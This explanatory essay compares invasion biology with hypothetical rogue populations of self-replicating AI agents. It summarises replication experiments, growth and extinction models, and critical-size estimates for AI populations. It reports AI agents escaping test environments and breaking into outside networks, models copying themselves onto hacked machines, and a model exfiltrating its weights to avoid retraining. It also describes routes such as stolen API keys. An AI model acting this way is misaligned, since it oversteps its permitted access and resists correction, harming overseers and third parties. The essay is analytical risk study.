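# Invasion biology and invasive species as models for rogue AI populations

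## Invasive species, rogue AI populations and the case for comparing them

Invasion biology is the branch of ecology that studies introduced species, which are species that people have moved, deliberately or accidentally, beyond their natural range. Ships carry marine animals in their ballast water, gardeners import shrubs, and caged birds escape. Most introduced species fail to persist, but some maintain their numbers without further arrivals and are called established species. A few of those spread widely and become invasive. In 2026, a few biologists, physicists and journalists used ideas from ecology and evolution to think about a newer worry, AI agents (AI models with the tools and memory to carry out tasks by themselves) that copy themselves outside human control. What can we learn about such agents from the record of introduced species?

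Nobody has yet documented a population of AI agents that sustains itself in this way, so evidence about how one would behave has to come from elsewhere. Invasion biology has many cases, and researchers have tested its ideas repeatedly. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues, 2024) draws on about 1,100 studies that test the field's well-known hypotheses. Whether any of this applies to software is a separate question.

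The Convention on Biological Diversity defines an invasive species as one that spreads beyond its natural range and threatens biological diversity. Other definitions require only spread, and Musseau and colleagues report that ecologists still disagree about the definition. Leaving harm out is more useful for a comparison with AI, because the questions of whether an AI population will spread and whether it will do damage may well have different answers.

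### The stages of an invasion

For years botanists mostly described invasions in terms of barriers that a plant has to get over, while zoologists described them in terms of stages that an animal population passes through. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two schemes into one, with four stages and at least one barrier in each.

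Transport means crossing the geographic barrier, such as an ocean or mountain range, that kept the species in its native range. Introduction means escaping into the new environment past a barrier that people put up, such as a cage, a quarantine laboratory or a garden hedge. Most house plants cross an ocean but never escape cultivation, while many insects and fungi skip this barrier because they were brought by accident. Establishment requires a population to survive and reproduce over several generations until it is self-sustaining. Spread requires it to disperse from the point of arrival and establish itself again and again, in places less and less like the first.

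The budgerigar, a small Australian parrot, has stopped at several points along this path. In Britain it is a common cage bird, and escaped birds soon die. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying flock survived and bred from 1972 to 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida the birds established themselves, spread quite widely and then declined, for reasons that Blackburn and colleagues list as unknown. A position on the scale therefore describes a population at a particular place and time, rather than a fixed property of the species.

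Different factors determine whether a species passes each stage. Trade and travel largely determine which species are moved. Whether a captive species escapes depends on the fence and the people who look after it. Establishment depends on more factors, including the species (how fast it reproduces, how specialised it is), the place (climate, enemies, partners such as pollinators) and the particular release, above all its propagule pressure, which is the number of individuals released and the number of separate releases. Because propagule pressure varies between introductions, a single failure is weak evidence that a species cannot establish in a place. Blackburn and colleagues give starlings in New York and pines in the South African fynbos, a shrubland, as examples of species that can succeed where an earlier introduction failed.

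To find out what gets a species through a stage of invasion, researchers therefore have to compare the species that passed that stage with those that reached it and failed. Comparing invasive garden plants with all the plants in the world may mostly show what gardeners like to buy. The same mistake is possible with AI, since an agent's skill at escaping a test environment doesn't show how long it would last outside.

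Lists of the stages of invasion often add impact as a fifth. Blackburn and colleagues deliberately left it out because a species can cause harm before it has gone through the other four. Their example is a single fox that reached Garden Island, in Western Australia, and had an impact there without an established population. Musseau and colleagues also keep impact separate from establishment and spread. All 39 major hypotheses on their list bear on what lets a species establish and spread or on what makes an ecosystem easy to invade. Only seven also address impact, two address how species arrive, and none directly concerns management. The list is not exhaustive, and these are hypotheses rather than findings, but anyone who borrows from invasion biology can expect more theory about spread than about harm.

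### How a population grows

Whether a population establishes depends in the end on whether births outrun deaths. Let N be the number of individuals, b the births per individual per year and d the deaths per individual per year. The growth rate, r, is b − d while the population is small. If r stays constant, then

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

where dN/dt is the speed at which the population changes, N₀ is the number at the start, t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. A positive r means exponential growth and a negative r means exponential decline.

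The reproduction number, R, expresses the same balance per lifetime instead of per year. It is the average number of offspring that one individual leaves while the population is small (for species with two sexes, biologists usually count daughters per mother). With constant rates, an individual lives 1/d years on average, so R = b/d, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 0. R does not measure how fast a population grows. A bacterium and an oak could both have an R of 2, but the bacteria would double their numbers within hours.

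No population grows exponentially for long. The carrying capacity, K, is the population size that the available resources can sustain, and the simplest way to bring it in is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), which gives N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)e^(−rt))

When N is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

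Suppose ten animals land on an island that can feed 1,000, with b = 0.8 and d = 0.3. Then r is 0.5, R is about 2.7, and the population at first doubles roughly every 17 months. After five years, the exponential equation gives 122 animals and the logistic gives 110, a gap that a field survey could easily miss. After ten years, they give 1,484 and 600, and after twenty, about 220,000 and 996. Early counts therefore provide very little information about how many animals the island can support.

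Now leave the births alone and raise the deaths to 0.9. The growth rate falls to −0.1, R to 0.89, and after ten years the equation leaves fewer than four animals. The animals on this second island still breed. Blackburn and colleagues make the same point about real introductions: individuals may survive and reproduce, and the population can still fail because its long-run growth rate is below zero. (Both equations also track averages. Ten actual animals can die out through bad luck even when r is positive.)

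### Weights, agents and instances

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a neural network. Once trained, it is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. To run the model, a computer, normally one with specialised chips, has to load the file and do the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can therefore run the model, and can run as many copies as the hardware will hold. Developers keep the weights of many of their strongest models secret, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

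A model becomes an agent when developers give it software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and keep notes from one step to the next. One running copy of an agent is an instance, and many instances can run at once. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) mention in *Ecology of AI Agents* that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at the same time on a single mathematical problem.

An AI agent can act in one place while its weights sit in another, and much confusion about "escaped" AI comes from conflating the two. In 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. But their weights never left OpenAI's machines, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that someone could, as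 a last resort, have unplugged those machines. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly distinguishes full escape, which remains hypothetical, from what AI systems have already done, which is to break out of places meant to hold them and into places meant to keep them out.

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents outside human control that adds new instances by its own actions. Crawley and Tanaka describe several ways it might do this. The agents could steal the digital keys that give paying customers access to a model, and run more agents at somebody else's expense. They could break into computers and install an open-weight model there, copy their own secret weights to an outside server, or recruit agents that are already running. Researchers have had some success in getting agents to copy themselves in tests, but Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks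 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who cautions that replicating a full language model is nothing like sending a small computer worm across a network.

### Who has made the comparison

The comparison with invasive species is less established than headlines suggest. In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, a PNAS paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), warned that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution and proposed controls on their replication. The release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, cites antibiotic resistance in bacteria, pesticide resistance in pests, the rabies virus and the breeding of farm animals, but does not mention invasive species. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the comparison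 in quotation marks, but no researcher in the article says it. A reply in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), welcomes evolutionary thinking about AI risk but, as its title indicates, rejects the alarm.

The comparison became explicit after the Hugging Face attack. Perrigo (2026) told readers who wanted to understand the risks of an AI escape to consider invasive species, in a September TIME article titled *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*. Around the same time, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said somebody should be modelling how many rogue AIs there are and what resources they might command. In the same remarks, which appear in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026), Achiam would not be "terribly surprised" if a few rogue AIs existed already, doubted that they would last long without substantial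 human support, and expected many of them within a few years. If Achiam is right about the present, any rogue AIs that exist today depend on people to survive, as the Tresco budgerigars did.

Crawley and Tanaka, who work in a Harvard programme on the physics of intelligence, published the ecological modelling in October 2026. They used the exponential growth equation with different symbols. In the simplest version, each agent tries to gain computing power once per interval τ. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ new agents on average, while a fraction μ of the existing agents drops out over the same interval. The growth rate is therefore (κq − μ)/τ, which is again births minus deaths. They then examine how cooperation between agents changes the result. They offer the model as a shared framework for discussion and don't claim that it makes precise predictions. They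 also assume that computing power never runs short, so their population has no carrying capacity. This assumption is reasonable early in an invasion but not after many years of growth.

### A proposed set of correspondences

None of these works fully maps the concepts of one field onto the other. The table below is a proposed mapping, with a reason to doubt each row in the right-hand column.

| In ecology | In a population of AI agents | Reason for doubt |
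|---|---|---|
| Species | Agent configuration: the model with its tools, memory and resource budget | Someone, perhaps the agent itself, can change a configuration in an afternoon |
| Individual | Instance | An operator can pause an instance, restore it or duplicate it midway through a task |
| Habitat | Computing hardware, with the electricity and accounts needed to use it | Nearly all of it has an owner who pays the bills and can switch it off |
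| Enemies (predators, parasites, diseases) | Defenders: security teams, monitoring software, companies that close accounts | Defenders can plan, share warnings and set out to remove every last instance |
| Introduction | Escape, or deliberate release by a person | An agent can act far away while its weights stay at home |

The row for individuals needs rules about what to count. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, which they call units, rather than machines, processes or requests to a model. A controlling agent and its internal helpers are one unit if they act as one system. Copying the weights onto a new server adds to the population only once an additional system is running there that can help to add more. Similarly, ecologists would not count a crate of seeds in a warehouse as a plant population. Without a rule like this, nobody can measure r, because measuring it requires a definition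 of a birth.

The introduction row is the most likely to mislead. Read strictly, introduction requires an agent to run on hardware beyond its developer's control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines, so on that reading they were still in captivity and had never been introduced, yet they did damage outside. The fox on Garden Island is only a partial parallel, because the fox had reached the island.

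## What self-replicating AI agents have been shown to do

### Three kinds of replicator

People use "self-replicating AI" for at least three different things, and what would stop one of them might do nothing to another.

An agent can copy its own weights onto another computer and run there. Each copy is then self-sufficient, so defenders have to find every one. But the new computer must be powerful enough to run the model, and most aren't.

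An agent can also multiply without copying any weights, by opening more sessions on a model that a company already hosts. It would pay for the sessions or use a stolen API key. The agent wouldn't need to find hardware to run the model, but every instance would depend on the company, which could shut down the whole population within hours by closing the accounts.

Instructions can also multiply without any new instance of an agent starting, when a text leads the agent that reads it to pass it on to other agents. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2024 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which a text of this kind spread from one AI application to another. A persona, meaning a character that a model takes on because of what it has read, could in principle spread the same way. Such a text is probably more like a parasite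 than an introduced plant, because it needs agents that are already running.

Nearly all the replication experiments test agents that copy model weights, so there is little evidence about agents that run on stolen accounts. These probably need less skill to multiply once they have an access key.

### The first tests

In a 2024 analysis, the evaluation group METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The analysis was not an experiment, and the most capable models at the time could not yet complete every step. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both once listed autonomous replication as an ability that called for safeguards, but both companies have since downgraded it.

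*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland, Pencharz and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying there for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five frontier models on them. The models succeeded at many of the components, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups.

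The models were further from replicating than this score suggests. It counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time would have about a 52% chance of passing (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The tasks were also tested separately, and an agent with a 50% chance at each of four steps in a row would complete all four about 6% of the time.

Other researchers tested copying from start to finish. An early paper from Fudan University reported that two open-weight models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. A commentary on it, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, points to statistical gaps and notes that the copies ran on a separate filesystem, which is much easier than getting one onto somebody else's computer. In 2025 Pan and colleagues reported 70% success with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32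 billion parameters, but they gave the agent direct access to the machine it was to copy itself onto, so the result may not hold where an agent has to gain access itself.

### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together in May 2026. They told an agent in a single prompt to break into a particular computer and install a working AI model there, then left it alone. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

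| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
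| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. The 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install a model, not whether it could replicate itself. The samples are also too small to rank the open-weight models with confidence, since 16 successes in 48 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 47%. However, the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

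Breaking into a target was easier for the agents than copying themselves onto it. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy behind in only two. The open-weight models that failed at the copying stage usually did so because the agent ran out of working memory or a transfer took too long. Better software might fix both problems.

For a population to grow, the copies must also be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B on new targets with different weaknesses. First-generation copies succeeded in 9% of runs and second-generation copies in 6%, again excluding refusals. In a separate run on machines the researchers had rented and prepared, Qwen3.6-27B spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt, before the researchers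 stopped it. They describe only one run of this kind, which shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

A population grows only if R, the average number of offspring an instance produces over its lifetime, is above 1. If an instance can make n attempts before somebody removes it, and each succeeds with probability p, then R = np. With a 6% success rate per attempt, an instance needs 17 attempts to get R above 1, and with a 33% rate it needs four. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take about 8 to 17 hours if failures last as long as successes. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to notice an intrusion.

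By this calculation, the success rates are already high enough. But it assumes that there is always another suitable target, and the experiment made targets especially easy to find. The researchers told the agent which computer to attack. Each target had a single, easy weakness, none of the usual defences, and the specialised chips needed to run the model. Few computers that face the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The agents can replicate, but nobody knows how many suitable computers would be available to them.

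### Cheap household devices

Self-replicating AI agents would have much more habitat if they could run on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this for Anthropic with small open-weight models. Unlike an ordinary computer worm, which follows a fixed program, an AI agent might work out how to run on an unfamiliar device.

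In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. It set up a different model, not a copy of itself, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. In another test, the researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three seconds.

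The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 量子位 reports that it reached seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 is too large to run on such devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model on the machines. Small models could do many of the individual steps but couldn't yet complete them all in sequence, so the installed copies would probably not have spread further on their own.

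Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. The weights stayed the same, so the later copies benefited from inherited notes. Few organisms have this kind of inheritance, and it is relevant to whether agents would evolve.

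Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population of self-replicating AI agents would double in days, and Nolan estimates "every few days". Nobody has observed such a population doubling in the wild. If the doubling time were three days, for example, the growth rate r would be ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 per day, and one infected device would become two million in roughly nine weeks if nothing slowed the spread.

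Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked TV boxes and routers, reached about two million devices at its peak. The researchers calculated, according to 量子位, that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, with a combined output equal to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, anyone could rent 40 of these chips for $100 to $160 an hour. A population on household devices would therefore have little computing power for its size. It would still be a concern because it would have no central point from which to shut it down and would be very hard to clear out.

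A home experiment suggests how tight the hardware is. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 1-billion-parameter model on a small household computer with 4 GB of memory. The model handled most of a short list of tasks, then tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A version four times the size would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. (This was one evening and six prompts, so it is an illustration more than a measurement.)

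### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target devices required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer went further, writing that the study had not demonstrated self-replication at all. The Dispute Index lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo as raising similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, instead took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

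Kurtzer is right about the Anthropic study on a strict definition, because the model that did the work never copied itself. The objection does not apply to the Palisade experiment, in which Qwen models broke into their targets and installed copies of themselves, which then did the same.

Air and colleagues measured whether a model can replicate if it tries (capability), not whether it would try (propensity). The evidence on propensity is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported no case of a model trying to replicate unprompted, although scores on its tests of the ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. After Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply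 with harmful requests, it copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

None of this makes deliberate release much less worrying. A person who wants a self-replicating agent can tell it to replicate, much as people have deliberately carried many species across oceans.

### Outside the laboratory

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a different sort of evidence, because nobody had prepared the target. OpenAI's agents left their testing environment, which resembles the stage of an invasion when an animal escapes from its enclosure. Common Dreams reports that three of Anthropic's frontier models also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during internal testing.

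The Hugging Face attack did not reach establishment or spread. To become established, the agents would have had to keep running and replacing their losses without OpenAI's hardware. The weights never left that hardware, so no copies of the agents could have survived a shutdown at OpenAI.

Different models carried out the attack and the self-replication in the Palisade experiments, so the two results together do not show that any one AI agent can do everything an invader needs to do. The agents that broke into a real company were frontier models. Nolan writes that some of these may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters, which would be nearly 200 times as many as Qwen3.6-27B has. Models of that size need data centres. The models that copied themselves were small enough to move, but Air and colleagues tested them only on targets that had been made easy, not on a defended network. The gap between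 the two groups will narrow as small models improve.

No one has documented an AI population that already sustains itself outside a test, though there are suspicions. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, wrote in October 2026: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Joshua Achiam has said that a few rogue AIs might already exist, but doubted that they would last long without people's help. A small population on household devices could go unnoticed for some time, and no experiment has yet measured how many instances a group would need to sustain itself.

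## Why most introductions fail

Ecologists have long asked how many individuals a population needs to last, because many of the groups that people release die out. Of the hypotheses that Musseau and colleagues compiled, two directly address the success of introductions. The tens rule is about how often introductions succeed, and the propagule pressure hypothesis is about why.

### The tens rule

The ecologist Mark Williamson developed the tens rule in a 1986 paper with a colleague and a 1996 book. The full rule is that about 10% of the species people transport escape into the wild, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of the established species become invasive. A species that has escaped would therefore have about a 1% chance of becoming invasive. Williamson counted any rate from 5% to 20% at each step as consistent with the rule.

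Even with that margin, most data don't fit the tens rule. Of the 74 published tests collected by Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, only 28% supported it. Vertebrates fitted it worst. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covered all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the species that people took across the Atlantic became established, and about half of those spread. In an article from the Cary Institute, Jeschke notes that this gives an introduced vertebrate a 25% chance of becoming invasive, while most risk assessments used a 1% figure that came from plants. A worldwide analysis, *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008), also found rates far above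 the tens rule. For vertebrates, the hardest step was being introduced in the first place, since people had introduced only about 5% of the native species.

Plants come closer to 10%, but the rule still underestimates them. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, used records of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. A summary from their research centre, NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), gives an average of 17–25% of established plants becoming invasive, with rates as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands. (They count a plant as invasive only if it does harm, whereas Jeschke and Strayer count any established species that spreads, so the plant and vertebrate figures aren't strictly comparable.)

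The failure rate also depends on how long species have had to establish. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 420 (5.3%) had established outside gardens. Among the 815 species that arrived more than 80 years before 1999, the share was 31%, compared with 4.4% of later arrivals. Some species now counted as failures may therefore establish later.

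The 31% is probably too high, however. The Hawaiian checklist gives a date of first collection for only 44% of the species. About 89% of the plants that escaped have a date, compared with about 41% of the others. If many of the undated plants are old arrivals that never escaped, the true share for old arrivals is lower.

Unrecorded failures distort the animal figures too. Williamson returned to the problem with two critics of the high success rates in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012). The paper found that success rates are inflated by poor information about failed introductions and by a habit of reporting invasive species more than harmless ones. Suppose people release 100 species and ten establish themselves. If naturalists record all ten successes but only ten of the 90 failures, the apparent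 success rate is 50%, the rate Jeschke and Strayer found. Records would have to be very incomplete to produce the whole difference, so unrecorded failures probably explain only part of it. Most plant introductions fail, but the chance of success for birds and mammals may be closer to even.

No such percentage exists for AI agents, and borrowing one from biology would be a mistake because the rates differ so much even between plants and birds. Records of escaped agents would also be incomplete, but they could miss survivals as well as failures. A company that shuts down an escaped agent may not tell anyone, and a group of agents that survived would have good reason to hide.

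### Dying out by bad luck

A group can die out even in a place that suits it. If a species' births exceed its deaths by a quarter, then R, the average number of offspring per lifetime, is 1.25, and the population grows on average. But a single founder may well die before it reproduces, or its few offspring may.

Let x be the probability that the line of one founder eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to this founder is either its death or a birth. With five births for every four deaths, the chance that death comes first is 4/9, and then the line is finished. Otherwise there are two individuals, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability x². So

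x = 4/9 + (5/9)x²

The solutions are 1 and 0.8, and the smaller one is correct when births exceed deaths. In general, the probability that a line dies out is 1/R if R is above 1, and 1 otherwise. A group of n founders fails only if all n lines die out, which has probability 0.8ⁿ if the lines are independent. The table compares this species with one that barely replaces itself.

| Founders | Chance of dying out, R = 1.25 | Chance of dying out, R = 1.02 |
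|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 91% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 50 | about 0.001% | 37% |
| 100 | practically zero | 14% |

A population therefore needs an R above 1 to last, but a small one can still easily die out. An AI instance that got 17 attempts at the 6% success rate from the Palisade experiment would have an R of 1.02, and the line it started would still die out about 96% of the time. This is slightly below the 98% in the table because the number of offspring varies less. If a hundred such instances acted independently, all their lines would die out less than 2% of the time.

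The assumption that founders survive or die independently is a strong one. One hard winter can kill every bird in a flock, and the fates of AI agents may be even more closely linked. If ten instances run on one stolen account, closing it removes all ten, so their chance of survival is closer to that of one founder than of ten. But anyone who kept an AI agent's files can restart it, which isn't possible with an animal population that has died out.

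### Propagule pressure

Propagule pressure combines the size of each release with the number of releases. If each individual has an independent probability p of starting a line that lasts, the probability that a release of n individuals establishes a population is

E = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, as in the example above, a release of ten founders succeeds 89% of the time. After k releases of n founders each, the probability that at least one has succeeded is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵏ. By this formula, 20 individuals have the same chance of success whether they arrive together or in four groups of five.

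Splitting an introduction into several releases does make a difference once individuals released together face the same conditions. Suppose every newcomer dies in half of all years. A single release of 20 then succeeds about 49% of the time, because it fails if the year is bad. With four releases of five in different years, at least one succeeds about 81% of the time.

The best summary of the evidence is Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*. They searched about 3,000 papers and kept 56 studies, which reported 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment. Most concerned vertebrates, and only ten plants. The average effect was 0.47 (95% range 0.34 to 0.59), where zero means no relationship. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, so propagule pressure is important, but most of the variation has other causes.

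The effect was weaker in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner. It was also weaker in analyses that accounted for other factors. But it was present in every subset that Cassey and colleagues examined, from small experiments to global surveys, and they found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. The estimate was higher (0.74) for the well-documented bird releases in New Zealand, which some researchers had suspected were the main source of the pattern, but its range of uncertainty overlapped the general average.

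Historical releases have a weakness as evidence, because people may have released more individuals of hardy species that would have done well anyway. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the number of founders. In the eleven studies that supplied raw experimental data, ten times as many founders raised the odds of success about 11-fold. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if ten founders had a 20% chance of success, 100 would have about a 74% chance.

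Most of the change came between 10 and 100 founders. That is more founders than a species with R = 1.25 should need, according to the formula for independent founders. Perhaps many of these populations could barely replace themselves, like the one in the right-hand column of the table. Perhaps their members tended to die together, or small groups had some extra disadvantage. We can't tell from the figures alone which of these explanations apply.

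Claims that a handful of animals founded a lasting population often turn out to be poorly supported when somebody checks them. In *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common*, Corbett King and Reed (2016) traced 23 such claims about groups of fewer than 30 birds and found support for only two. One was about tree sparrows in St. Louis. The other involved roughly a dozen canaries on Midway, a Hawaiian island, where people had removed the cats beforehand and then fed the birds for years. In most of the other cases, nobody had recorded how many birds there were to begin with, or there had been more releases nearby. For example, the figure of 10 to 20 founding bulbuls in Miami was a guess that two researchers had made by working backwards from the population's later size.

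Small groups do sometimes succeed. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* describes five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 and started an invasion that crossed Europe in less than three decades. This is consistent with the theory, which gives five founders about a two-in-three chance even at R = 1.25. Repeated introductions don't guarantee success either, since rabbits reached Australia many times before one release took off.

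### Populations that live on new arrivals

Cutting the number of arrivals makes establishment less likely, and it can also shrink a population that already looks established. Suppose that 50 animals reach an island every year and that the population there, left to itself, would lose 25% a year. If N is this year's number, next year's is

0.75N + 50

The population levels off at 50/0.25 = 200, where losses equal arrivals. An island that starts empty has 50 animals after one year, about 153 after five and about 189 after ten. A visitor who counted around 200 animals year after year, some of them with young, would probably conclude that the species had established itself. But if the arrivals stopped, only about 11 would be left ten years later.

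A steady number of rogue AI agents would be just as ambiguous. The agents could be replacing their own losses, or people could keep releasing new ones while others escape from test environments. To tell the difference, investigators would have to find out where each new instance came from. This would be worth the trouble, because stopping the releases and escapes would end the problem if the population depended on them, but would do very little if the agents were replacing their own losses.

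### The Allee effect

An individual in a small group often does worse on average than one in a large group, unlike in the examples so far. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Clyde Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Animals in small groups may also struggle to find a mate, notice a predator or hunt. Ecologists call this disadvantage of small numbers the Allee effect.

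A weak Allee effect slows the growth of small populations, while a strong one makes them shrink. A simple way to write the strong version is to add a term to the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

Here A is the threshold, K is the carrying capacity as before, and r now only sets the speed. If A is 50 and K is 1,000, a group of 40 dwindles and a group of 60 grows towards 1,000. Bad luck can finish off a small group that would have grown on average. Below an Allee threshold, by contrast, decline is the average outcome, and the group needs good luck to escape it. (Pest managers can use this by pushing a population under its threshold and letting it die out.)

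Repeated arrivals can carry a population over the threshold. If the island species from the last example could sustain itself in groups of more than 150, the 50 yearly arrivals would get it there by the fifth year. After that, the population would sustain itself even if the arrivals stopped.

It is hard to show that an Allee effect caused a particular failure. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a global data set in which 744 of 1,466 bird introductions (51%) failed to establish a population, and treats this as consistent with models in which small groups vanish and large ones spread. But bad luck, or releasing birds in places where they couldn't live, could also explain the failures.

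### A threshold for AI agents

An AI agent doesn't need a mate, but it might still do better in a group if many agents together can break into a computer that one agent couldn't. Crawley and Tanaka built their model around this possibility.

When their agents work alone, there is no critical size. Doubling the group doubles both the additions and the losses, so all that counts is whether each agent succeeds often enough. In the cooperative version, all N agents join in a single attempt during each interval τ. It succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κ new agents for every existing one, while a fraction μ drops out as before:

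τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N) is above the critical success probability, p_crit = μ/κ. Increasing the group's size can raise p(N) above p_crit even though no single agent has become more capable.

To work out how p rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Going one step deeper multiplies the number of paths by a factor B. They assume that extra depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, at a rate ρ, and that N agents who share their discoveries do N times the useful work of one. Because the work grows exponentially with depth, a much larger group gets only slightly deeper. The result is

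p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where N_ref is the size of a group that somebody has tested, p_ref is that group's success probability, and β = ρ/ln B measures the gain from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

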